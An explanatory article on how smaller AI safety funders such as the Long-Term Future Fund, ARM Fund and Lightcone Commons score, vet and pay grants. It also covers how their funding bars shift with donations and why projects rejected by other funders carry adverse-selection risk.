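# How smaller AI safety funders evaluate applicants, check them and report results

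## What are the smaller AI safety funders, and how does one of their grants work?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, in the worst case human extinction. Companies, universities and governments pay for some of it. Much of the rest starts with a small grant, such as a few months' living costs for one researcher or seed money for a nonprofit that has not hired anyone yet. Small funders specialise in these grants. At most of these funders, only a few people make the decisions. Many of them also have another job, and they often know the applicants.

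### Who the funders are

The oldest model is the pooled donor fund. Donors give to a common fund, and a few fund managers evaluate applications and vote on which ones to support. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked this way from 2017 to 2026, making mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2020 the LTFF had five managers, all volunteers.

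The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) spun out of the LTFF in December 2023 and funds only AI work. The ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists sample grants ranging from $12,321 for a four-month research visit to $231,608 for two years of surveys on AI governance. The fund's team made all of these grants while working for the LTFF. EA Funds added the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in August 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have paid into the AI Safety Fund alongside several philanthropies, according to the *AI Safety Fund* page of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body.

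Some platforms provide services that help other funders make grants. Manifund is a website where projects post public proposals and "regrantors", individuals given a budget by a donor, can fund them on their own judgement. It also handles payments for others. Manifund's *find funding fast* describes one such arrangement in 2026, for a new $1 million grant round run by a separate team. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026 while also serving as an LTFF manager, lets several funders share one pool of applications and evaluators and split the cost of grants. It normally charges funders 5% on top of each grant, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow.

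Some funders are private donors who take advice from a few people. The best known is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the fund's round for the second half of 2023, six "recommenders" advised Tallinn and a second funder, the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists six recommenders for the next year's main track and three for each of two special tracks. Tallinn's giving is not small in dollars, but as with the other funders, the judgement of a few people steers it. On a smaller scale, Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of "microgranting", opened a programme the same day, and soon made ten grants of $10,000 each.

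These types overlap a good deal. For example, the LTFF and the ARM Fund each planned to put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, alongside Tallinn's money.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's main large institutional funder, has directed more than $8 billion to AI safety and other causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to the nonprofit Redwood Research, which is slightly more than the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. EA Funds argued when it launched TAIF that funders of that size can rarely spare the staff time for a $25,000 request, so an applicant's first grant has to come from another funder.

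### The life of a $40,000 grant

Suppose a software engineer asks a pooled fund for a $40,000 stipend to spend six months on alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The engineer fills in a form describing the project, who is involved and what the money would pay for. After that, the LTFF and the ARM Fund follow much the same process, and the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the steps in order.

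One fund manager acts as the application's "principal investigator", weighing the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, writing up the assessment, and scoring the application from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the write-up and add their scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which the ARM Fund put at somewhere between 2.5 and 3. With a threshold of 2.9, the engineer would get the grant with scores of 4, 3 and 2, which average 3.0. If the third manager had given a 1 instead, the average would have been 2.7 and the fund would have rejected the application.

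This procedure can be shorter in a busy year. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an LTFF manager wrote that a single manager was evaluating the vast majority of grants, after which the fund's chair gave each a quick sanity check. The engineer's $40,000 grant might then depend on two people, one of whom had looked at it only briefly.

The size of a request alone does not show whether the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would fund it. In August 2023, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* sorted invented but representative grants into five tiers by how much the fund would have to raise before it could afford them. The first tier included $40,000 for a senior contractor whom a leading safety organisation badly needed. The last included a six-month, $40,000 stipend for a junior software engineer doing alignment research. Reaching that tier would have meant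 setting the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a fund will still make a grant, lower than the LTFF ever had. An applicant like the engineer would therefore need a strong record or a year when the fund had plenty of money.

After the managers approve a grant, reviewers with different expertise, especially in charity law, carry out due diligence before any money is released, checking the grantee and whether the payment is legal. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the charity that housed the fund did this. The LTFF's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) opened with a warning that everything in it was only a recommendation until those checks were complete. According to the ARM Fund, almost all approved applications pass. Grant administrators then send the engineer an agreement to sign, and they arrange the transfer. According to an older guide for applicants, *things i often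 tell people about applying to ea funds*, payments were normally made about once a month, or faster on request.

It is much less clear what happens at the end of the six months. The ARM Fund's description of its process ends with the paperwork and doesn't mention a final report from the grantee. An engineer who hopes for a second grant has a reason to write one anyway, for the fund's managers to read. The public is more likely to see a short entry written by the fund, which mostly explains what the money was for. Since November 2021, applicants to EA Funds have been free to decline even this public report, under a policy that abergal and Jonas_ (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*.

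### Why a fund needs a host charity

The LTFF was a pot of money, a name and a group of people who made recommendations. It was never a legal entity, so other organisations had to receive the donations, sign contracts, send money abroad and answer to regulators. Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of UK and US charities, did this for most of the LTFF's life. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had been a project inside EV, took over in July 2025.

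When EA Funds and CEA announced their merger, they acknowledged that EA Funds had a turnover of at least $10 million and made grants in many countries under complicated rules, but had only two full-time employees. Most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. A team that small could hardly run its own legal and finance departments. As host, CEA promised to keep each fund's donations separate, so that it could not spend money meant for AI safety grants on its own running costs.

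A host is even more necessary when the grantee is an individual. A charity can give to another registered charity fairly easily, but before it pays a stipend to one engineer, someone must establish that the work counts as charitable. Lightcone Commons decides this for each individual applicant and, if the work qualifies, provides fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity lends its legal status to a project that has none. For grants that don't count as charitable, it uses a separate company, which signs a contract with the recipient.

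This arrangement leaves a fund dependent on the organization that administers it. The move from EV to CEA stopped all processing of new grants from June 1 to July 31, 2025, as EA Funds had warned applicants. Afterwards the LTFF served registered charities first and asked individuals to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, so a lone engineer would have waited longer regardless of the quality of the research. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund also lost its outside administrator. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum had to take over the fund's management itself.

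### The growth and closure of the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, according to its *May 2021* report. Bergal explained in *December 2021 grant recommendations* that the fund had applied to large institutions for money in the second half of 2021 so that it could afford every grant above its bar. Historically, about 40% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, so the LTFF was partly passing on, in smaller grants, money from the funder it complemented.

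The Long-Term Future Fund made about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022, Zhang reported. In the same discussion, one manager estimated that the fund did this with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. The fund counted 878 applications and 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, with an average grant of $34,600. If the staffing estimate is right, each full-time equivalent had nearly 600 applications a year to handle, on top of fundraising and reporting. That is perhaps three or four hours per application, which partly explains why two people might decide on a $40,000 grant.

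The fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million before it closed, according to EA Funds. It made nearly a third of those grants, worth nearly a third of the money, in 2022.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) chose to close it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave three reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. First, few others made grants in AI safety when the LTFF began, but by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes for the same sort of applicant. Second, the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Third, the unusual grants that Parikh liked best were the ones that caused legal trouble for the fund's host.

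Parikh also argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they struggle to form the deep convictions needed to back a good idea nobody else likes. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it paid for. Parikh conceded, though, that dedicated staff do help with processing many small grants. The LTFF's successor, TAIF, instead has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds justified the choice by pointing to its Animal Welfare Fund, which did well after its chair went full-time. But that success was mainly in strategy and fundraising, so it is weak evidence that full-time evaluators pick better projects.

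About three quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and the LTFF's managers kept the final say on those grants. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, became a seed grant for TAIF. The managers decided not to give TAIF the Long-Term Future Fund name, because they thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own. TAIF expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000 and promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026.

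EA Funds timed the launch because it believed that a lot of money was about to arrive and that there were too few organisations to absorb it. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that, at the closing price of $87.64 four days later, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were worth about $144 billion. That total excludes the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes the promise as "voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake held by OpenAI's foundation at about a further $130 billion. Most Anthropic staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until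 spring 2027, the totals move with the share price, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to global health, animal welfare or the labour market. But 0.1% of the $144 billion would be $144 million, about four times what the LTFF's managers gave away in nine years, and mistakes in choosing among applicants would waste proportionally more money.

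## How does a small fund decide which applications to support?

A small fund relies on a few people's opinions of each application, so it needs a rule for when they disagree. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, as the ARM Fund does. Lightcone Commons instead has its evaluators rank applications and lets each funder decide whose ranking to follow. The two rules can lead to very different results for a project that one expert loves and another thinks harmful.

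### What a score means

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained in August 2023 that its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 mostly by judging how likely each one was to reach the funding bar, not how much good each dollar would do. They scored carefully when a project was close to the bar and more loosely when it was obviously good or bad, so a project averaging 4.5 was not reliably better than one averaging 3.5. Scoring this way saved time, but it makes the old scores a poor guide to which grants the managers thought were best.

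The LTFF raised its bar over time, requiring an average score above 2.0 until November 2022, above 2.5 from then until July 2023, and above 2.9 in August 2023. Suppose three managers score a proposal for a new way of studying the inner workings of AI models. Two give it 5 and 4. The third gives it −1, fearing that AI companies would use the results to build more powerful systems sooner. The average is about 2.67, so the proposal would pass in June 2023 but fail in August with the same scores.

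Raising the bar also gives a lone opponent more power. If two managers give a project the maximum score of 5, the third has to score it −4 to stop it when the bar is 2.0, but only −2.5 when the bar is 2.5 and −1.3 when it is 2.9. One manager has a much harder time blocking a project on a larger panel. If four managers give a 5 and one gives a −5, the average is 3.0 and the project still passes. A high bar and a small panel together therefore favour projects that no manager objects to. At the LTFF, other managers could add scores but did not have to. If only the principal investigator scored an application, whether a divisive project was funded depended largely on who received it.

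The scores are also limited by how well the scorers understand the work. When the LTFF was looking for a new chair in 2023, Zhang listed deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment, first among the qualities the chair should have. Zhang did not think the chair had to be a leading scientist, but warned against letting mediocre scientists or people without technical training set a research agenda by default. Zhang, who was then working for the fund nearly full-time, admitted to being only an okay fit by that standard.

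### What evaluators look for

The ARM Fund has published the criteria that its managers broadly share. The managers want a "theory of change", an account of how the work would reduce the risks from AI. They prefer a concrete account but will accept a vaguer one if the project looks good enough in other ways. They also look at what the applicant has already done. People with no experience in AI safety can still get a grant if there are other signs that they would do great work.

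When the managers consider cost, they ask what the next dollar would do. The ARM Fund's example is a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but would have no equally good use for millions. An organisation can therefore have an excellent record and still be a poor choice for a grant, because other donors have already paid for its best work. (A refusal by another funder is harder to interpret, since it may or may not reflect something the fund doesn't know.)

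A grant can also be worth making for what the managers would learn from it. While they worked for the LTFF, the ARM Fund's managers were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders were then sceptical of anything less technical than a paper or a dense blog post. The managers paid partly to find out whether videos could work. They have kept funding Miles and consider the first grant one of their better ones.

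A fund may turn down competent applicants because they or their work could do harm. The ARM Fund worries most about work that would speed up AI progress and leave less time to prepare for it, and about "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous system look safer than it is. It also avoids applicants who might commit academic fraud or make it harder for others to speak openly. Zhang was hesitant to recommend organisations whose leaders seemed unusually likely to be dangerous to the people around them. The LTFF said that, however much money it had, it would never fund a project that its managers expected to do net harm.

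The criteria include no rule for weighing a strong record against a vague theory of change, or a small chance of harm against a large chance of progress. The ARM Fund's managers also disagree about which dangers AI poses and when. Zhang and Parikh noted that if the LTFF had only $100,000 to spend in six months, some managers and advisers would refuse every biosecurity project, while others would still fund one. Two evaluators can therefore agree about an applicant's talent and still give the application scores several points apart.

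### How the bar follows the money

The LTFF tried to spend donations within months of receiving them. It might spread donations from an unexpectedly good August over the autumn, but it did not normally save for later years. The managers did not consider themselves experts on when the field would need money most, and they could not invest reserves as aggressively as a rich donor could. Donors had also complained about funds that left donations unspent. With no savings, the fund had to raise its bar for grants whenever donations fell behind applications.

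The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023. According to its *April 2023* (2023) report, it spent about $1 million a month that spring and had $992,871 left on July 3. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, was replacing its direct grants with an offer to match small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million in total. The fund's managers put on hold the bottom 40% or so of the grants above its funding bar and tried to refer some of the applicants to other funders (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

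The fund also calculated that 28% of its grants from earlier in 2022 would have failed the higher bar it was using by the time of the report. This assumes that managers scored consistently over time, which is doubtful, because a manager deciding whether a project deserved more than 2.0 had little reason to care whether it deserved a 2.4 or a 2.6.

In August 2023, the LTFF published five tiers of invented grants, each with an assumed six-month budget. To build the tiers, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score, then added up their costs from the top to see how far down the list each budget would reach. Parikh and Zhang picked applications at random from each tier, and Zhang combined them into invented ones so that nobody could recognise a real applicant. The table shows some of the invented grants and the budget for each tier.

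| Six-month budget | Funding bar | Grants that become affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
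| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate, whose earlier grant had no substantial results, to change research area ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); a trip to present an alignment paper at a conference ($2,000) |

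The actual bar of 2.9 lay between the $1 million and $5 million rows. The physics student would probably have been funded, and the master's graduate might well not have been.

The order of the table has little to do with how much each applicant requested. The $2,000 trip is in the bottom row because the managers did not think the research was especially important, while a request for sixty times as much is in the second row. Applicants near the top usually have a stronger record or would work more directly on a serious risk. But Parikh and Zhang left out most of what they would know about a real applicant, and they stressed that the applicant's quality and fit with the project weigh heavily in actual decisions, so the table is a better guide to what a donation would have funded than to an applicant's chances of getting a grant.

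A fund with plenty of money does not necessarily lower its bar to spend it all. While the LTFF's bar was 2.0, the fund never spent $7.5 million in six months because too few applications cleared the bar. The managers thought that with $10 million, they might have started their own projects instead of lowering the bar further.

The bar for funding could rise or fall again. If the AI companies' new shareholders give heavily, funders may support projects that the LTFF would have turned away. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, pointed out that much of the field's money depends on the value of those same companies. Chen suspects that this is also true of established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within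 two years. One respondent cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. That is only a guess, but a crash would put many small funders in the LTFF's July 2023 position at the same time.

### Applications that could go either way

Zhang described a common borderline case. Someone who is about to leave an elite university, or has just left, asks for 6 to 12 months' living costs to explore a research idea. A fairly prominent mentor is excited about the idea, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The applicant has joined reading groups or gone to conferences and seems more capable than average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application scored a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so it would have succeeded before November 2022 but failed afterwards.

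A longer record, signs of rare talent or more evidence of dedication could tip Zhang towards supporting an applicant. Dishonesty and a tendency to take risky steps without consulting others counted against them. Zhang also gave weight to rumours of bad conduct not quite serious enough for a formal investigation. Considering such rumours is understandable when a fund is backing someone with a short record, but applicants can't answer a rumour if they don't know the evaluator has heard it.

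In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more invented applications, modelled on ones it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The requests ranged from $6,000 to $175,000 and totaled $566,000. On paper, several of these applicants look much stronger than Zhang's recent graduate. One had advised DNA synthesis companies and government agencies on security, and wanted $105,000 to develop standards for screening the DNA such companies make. An expert in international law wanted $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance for Yale University Press. The smallest request came from someone with a full-time industry job, who would spend weekends looking for readable programs that could replace parts of a language model.

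The fund did not mark which of the nine applications had passed. A reader complained about this, and also asked whether a rejected applicant could have succeeded by asking for 10% to 25% less. The missing verdicts matter little to donors, since an additional dollar would have funded work of roughly this quality either way, but they matter more to applicants, who cannot tell from a mixed list of near-misses and narrow successes what made the difference. The question about price is useful because, if managers score a project only at the price requested, they cannot tell from that score whether the first half alone would have been especially good value.

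### Betting on a few big successes

The ARM Fund practises hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. It compares itself to a venture capital firm. It gives the example of a niche policy proposal, which governments may ignore completely but which could also have an outsized influence on them.

Suppose a $40,000 grant has a 5% chance of producing something worth $2 million and will otherwise produce nothing. Its expected value is $100,000, so a fund should make it and keep making grants like it, even though about 19 out of 20 will fail. If the chance of success is only 1%, the expected value is $20,000 and the fund is wasting its money. The fund therefore has to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, but it will learn only slowly from its results whether it can. After 20 grants, a fund that picks 5% projects still has a 36%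 chance of having no successes, while a fund that picks 1% projects has an 18% chance of having at least one.

This partly supports the complaint that hits-based giving excuses weak scrutiny. Careful and careless evaluators can both say they expected their failures. A list of successes does not show which kind of evaluator a funder is, because someone chose the successes afterwards. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists Apollo Research among its successes. Apollo tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) and has grown from eight people to around forty. Three of Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023, but Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already put in $2 million, which Manifund acknowledges makes the example less exciting.

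However, there is evidence that evaluators count past failure against applicants. The computer science graduate in the table's fourth row had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety and had little to show for it. The managers' scores for applications like this one would not have cleared any bar above 2.0. If the managers had been using hits-based giving to excuse failure, they could have blamed the first result on bad luck.

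Evaluators can also fund a project that may fail, after checking what they can beforehand. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, supports long shots in many fields. It funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), and turned some down because its evaluators could not judge them in enough depth. One of the 42 was from Markus Englund, who got $50,000 for software that detects fabricated research data. Alexander likes such projects but does not always expect them to succeed. Englund, however, had already built the tool, run it on 92 published papers and found irregularities in five.

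The comparison with venture capital fails when a grant could do harm. An investor in a failed company usually loses no more than the investment, but a bad safety grant can leave the world worse off than no grant at all. The ARM Fund acknowledges this. It accepts that some projects will achieve nothing, but tries to screen out projects with a substantial chance of causing serious damage. The complaint about scrutiny is strongest when a part-time manager has only a few hours for each application, because small probabilities are hard to estimate well even with plenty of time.

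Averaging scores is also poorly suited to finding hits, because bold projects tend to divide people. Under a bar of 2.9, a proposal with scores of 5, 4 and −1 fails with an average of about 2.7, while one that all three managers quite like can pass. One remedy is to let a single enthusiastic manager approve a grant.

### Ranked lists instead of votes

Lightcone Commons' application form has only four required sections, which applicants can keep editing after submission. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the platform's funders and evaluators can read applications by default and may show them to outside references for their opinion. Funders and evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied.

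Each evaluator then writes a "funding order", the order in which they would hand out money if they were the only funder in the round. For example, an evaluator might give the first $50,000 to one project and divide the next $100,000 between that project and a second one. Because the list specifies amounts, it can show that the first half of a project's funding is good value and the second half is not. Funders write similar lists, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might follow one evaluator's list for the first $500,000 and then divide further money between two evaluators' lists.

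Funders and evaluators don't vote on grants and can't block each other's. If one evaluator ranks a project first and everyone else dislikes it, the project still gets money as long as a funder trusts that evaluator. This helps unusual ideas, but a harmful project also needs only one supporter backed by a funder. The ARM Fund's screening for harm covers only its own share of the money. Habryka can refuse to send a grant through the platform's own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly.

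The platform also has a rule for sharing costs. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that donors would each rather give last, because once others have paid for a popular project, they can spend their own money on things only they care about. The rule therefore splits a project's cost among the funders who want it, in proportion to what each is giving away in the round. For example, a funder with $10 million might want a project to receive up to $120,000, while a funder with $2 million wants it to receive up to $180,000. They share the first $120,000 five to one, paying $100,000 and $20,000, and the smaller funder pays the other $60,000 alone. A funder could still leave the project off its list and hope somebody else pays. Lightcone Commons concedes the method is imperfect but considers it good enough.

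An evaluator whose list guides $1 million earns $20,000 from the platform's 2% evaluator fee. The payment makes it easier to recruit busy people, but it rewards them for winning funders' trust, whether or not their judgments are right. Evaluators also earn less if they decide that few applications deserve money. Funders can protect themselves by reading the evaluators' reasoning and watching their recorded debates before deciding whom to follow. In the Lightcone Commons launch post, Habryka advised funders to set aside about 10 hours for this if they did not already trust any of the evaluators.

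A funder can give an individual a budget for urgent grants that can't wait for the quarterly round. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also allocates it money, the first $10,000 goes back into the person's budget. If the round allocates nothing, the budget normally stays smaller. People who spot good projects early can therefore keep making grants, while those who often back projects that the round doesn't fund run out of money, even if some of those projects were good.

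The method descends from the S-process, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses. Each recommender in the S-process draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable another dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. Software then simulates giving out the money in small amounts, each to the applicant for whom more money would be most valuable. Funders use similar curves to divide their money among the recommenders. Because the curves work for any budget, the total can change late in the process. The fund recommended $9.16 million in one 2023 round, excluding a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million but recommended $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Its recommenders must at least skim every application in a round, whereas Lightcone Commons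 lets evaluators keep to the subjects they know.

Lightcone Commons closed applications for its first round on August 23, 2026, and planned to announce recommendations by October 23. Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million. Provisional pledges came to roughly $24 million, though any funder could still withdraw. The largest were $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Seven evaluators had agreed to take part by the launch: Habryka, Parikh, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The platform has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them.

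### AI tools in the first sorting

Staff at Lightcone Commons read each application as it arrives, give it several ratings of one to five stars, and label its subject. They also attach a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Evaluators get a generous allowance for using large language models and a set of AI tools that Lightcone built for assessing applicants. They can use these however they like, because the platform has no required rubric.

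The staff's star ratings may matter more than the Pangram score. Evaluators do not have to read every application, so a low rating could mean that none of them reads it. A commenter on the launch post asked whether staff would check only for things like clarity and completeness, or would judge a project's likely impact by their own criteria. The Pangram score may help to catch mass-produced applications, but it may also count against good researchers who use a language model to draft the form because their written English is poor.

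The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also used AI to help its evaluators. In its 2026 round, software suggested improvements to the notes that recommenders write about applicants, using a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes. In the discussion of the Lightcone Commons launch, someone who helps run the process said this was one of perhaps five to ten ways the fund used AI that year.

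## Why might a project that others have rejected be a worse bet than it looks?

Better-informed funders take many of the good projects first, so the projects still looking for money include more than their share of bad ones, and a newcomer can't easily tell them apart. This is called adverse selection. Suppose a donor who is new to AI safety hears about a researcher who wants $60,000 for a year's work. The proposal is clear, two well-known people have endorsed it, and nobody has funded it yet. Without the donor knowing, two funds may have already refused the researcher, one of them after a phone call that it will never discuss in public.

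Stein-Perlman (2026) explains in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that when other funders could have paid for a project, a new grantmaker's money makes a difference only if none of them wanted to. If they knew something the new grantmaker doesn't, the new grantmaker should think less of the project.

### How much a refusal should count

Suppose 30 of 100 projects are good, and a fund accepts 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It funds 21 good projects and 14 bad ones, and rejects 9 good projects and 56 bad ones. A rejected project therefore has a 9 in 65 chance of being good, or about 14%, down from 30% before the review. If a second fund judges the rejected projects independently and with the same accuracy, a project that both funds reject has about a 6% chance of being good.

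The newcomer also reads the proposal and forms an opinion. The table assumes that the newcomer is exactly as accurate as the earlier funds.

| Earlier refusals | Chance the project is good | Chance once the newcomer also likes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| One | 14% | 36% |
| Two | 6% | 17% |

A newcomer who likes a project and doesn't know it has been refused twice will think it is probably good, when the real chance is about one in six. The newcomer has read the proposal as carefully as anyone else, and is wrong only in judging it as if no one had refused it.

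These percentages are invented, but banks face the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) uses nearly the same model, in which good and bad borrowers keep applying until a bank lends to them or every bank has refused. Each round of refusals leaves a worse pool. A new bank should suffer most, because everyone the older banks have turned down can apply to it at once. Shaffer checked this against nearly half a million quarterly records from US banks between 1986 and 1995. New banks wrote off fewer loans than average in their first year, but about twice as many as mature banks in years three to six, and the gap took until the tenth year to close. Inexperience could produce a similar pattern. Shaffer thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because regulators require new banks to hire experienced people for key positions, but the data could not rule it out.

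A donor who starts giving in 2026 or 2027 will meet a backlog of projects that other funders have rejected. A bank finds out within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, but a donor may not find out which grants failed.

### When a refusal means little

The calculation assumes that the earlier fund refused the project because it thought the project was bad. A fund that is short of money refuses good projects too. Suppose it can afford only half of the projects it likes and picks them at random. It then turns away about 20 of the 30 good projects and 63 of the 70 bad ones, so a refused project still has a 24% chance of being good. The LTFF had a similar shortage in mid-2023, although it used scores to choose which grants to put on hold. If a project falls outside a fund's scope, the refusal is no evidence about quality, because the fund would have refused the project however good it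 was.

Two refusals count as two pieces of evidence only if the funders decided independently. If both funds asked the same expert and followed the advice, the chance stays at 14% after the second refusal. Shared tastes have much the same effect. If every established fund distrusts applicants without technical degrees, five refusals mostly show that the applicant doesn't have one.

Sometimes a project lacks funding even though no funder has rejected it. Akash (2023), in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, argued that the regrantors paid by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, often backed people who would never have thought to apply to a fund. In the same exchange, Kat Woods, who ran a programme that showed applications to more than 50 funders, added that many projects have only part of their budget. The gap may only mean that the first funder was being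 careful with its money, rather than that it refused the project. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) also notes that a project known only through very private networks is less likely to have applied to the existing funds.

The donor usually doesn't know which of these cases applies. If half of the projects that reach a newcomer are fresh and half have been refused once on the merits, a project the newcomer likes has just under a 50% chance of being good. That is much less alarming than 17%, but a newcomer who assumed 60% would still be overconfident.

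### What earlier funders had found

Zhang wrote the post in August 2023, when several new grantmakers had appeared and some rich donors were thinking of making their own decisions. It describes cases mostly from the LTFF, with some details changed and some cases merged to protect the applicants. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of these projects.

Several applicants described their work in ways that non-specialists could not easily check. One academic proposed a promising line of research in a field that none of the LTFF's managers knew. Zhang asked around until a respected scientist in an adjacent field explained that the supposedly new idea was commonly studied there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline that rarely studies it. An acquaintance in that general area did not know the applicant's specialism, but thought the published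 work lacked rigour by the field's usual measures. A third application used many buzzwords and had some endorsements, but after careful reading the managers couldn't see how the project differed from ordinary research to make AI more powerful.

Other applicants had disappointed the LTFF before. One had taken a research grant, produced no results, not even negative ones, and never explained why. Another had produced results that the managers considered mediocre. Zhang thought this second problem was perhaps the most common on the list. It is also the easiest for a new donor to miss, because people don't announce that their results were mediocre.

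The most serious cases concerned the applicant's competence or conduct. In one, another grantmaker had refused the project and told Zhang about serious doubts over the leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could have serious consequences. In another, a fellow manager had heard rumours, and Zhang investigated and found enough to refuse the grant. Such an investigation might find, for example, credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts or harm to colleagues.

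The post also describes a case in which Zhang had milder worries about an applicant and began to look into them, but another funder paid first, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true. If the LTFF had been the only possible funder, its caution would have delayed or prevented a good project.

Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would approve them, only more slowly. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

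All this is one evaluator's account, and nobody else can check it because the cases are disguised to protect the applicants. Zhang chose them partly because they involved possible harm, so they don't show how common such problems are. The LTFF rejected most applicants simply because its managers didn't expect the results to justify the cost.

The managers had several reasons not to publish any of this. Their notes contained things people had told them in confidence. Public criticism takes time to write, and a fund that criticises a lone applicant looks like a bully. If the LTFF published its refusals, other funders might copy them, turning one small group's subjective opinion into the whole field's verdict. Good applicants might also stay away if a rejection could damage their reputation. Zhang added that other funders often didn't think to ask.

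Another obstacle, as a commenter in Akash's transcript pointed out, is that evaluators stop reading once an application is clearly below the bar, usually long before they could say with any confidence that the project is harmful. It is much easier to believe that a quarter of all applications would do harm than to name one that would. The fund may therefore have no well-founded warning to pass on, even if it wants to.

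### Chen's comparison with seed investing

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, replied to Zhang's post that the examples made checking with the LTFF seem more worthwhile, but that Manifund probably shouldn't spend much effort on adverse selection. Chen thought that funding work on the long-term future was more like investing in very young companies than like admitting a class of university students. An investor can accept losing money on 99 companies if the hundredth is Facebook, whereas a university needs to avoid bad choices because its prestige and the benefit that students get from each other depend on the average. Chen's reservations were that impact is much harder to measure than a start-up's financial results, and that a fund with few bad grants may find it easier to raise money.

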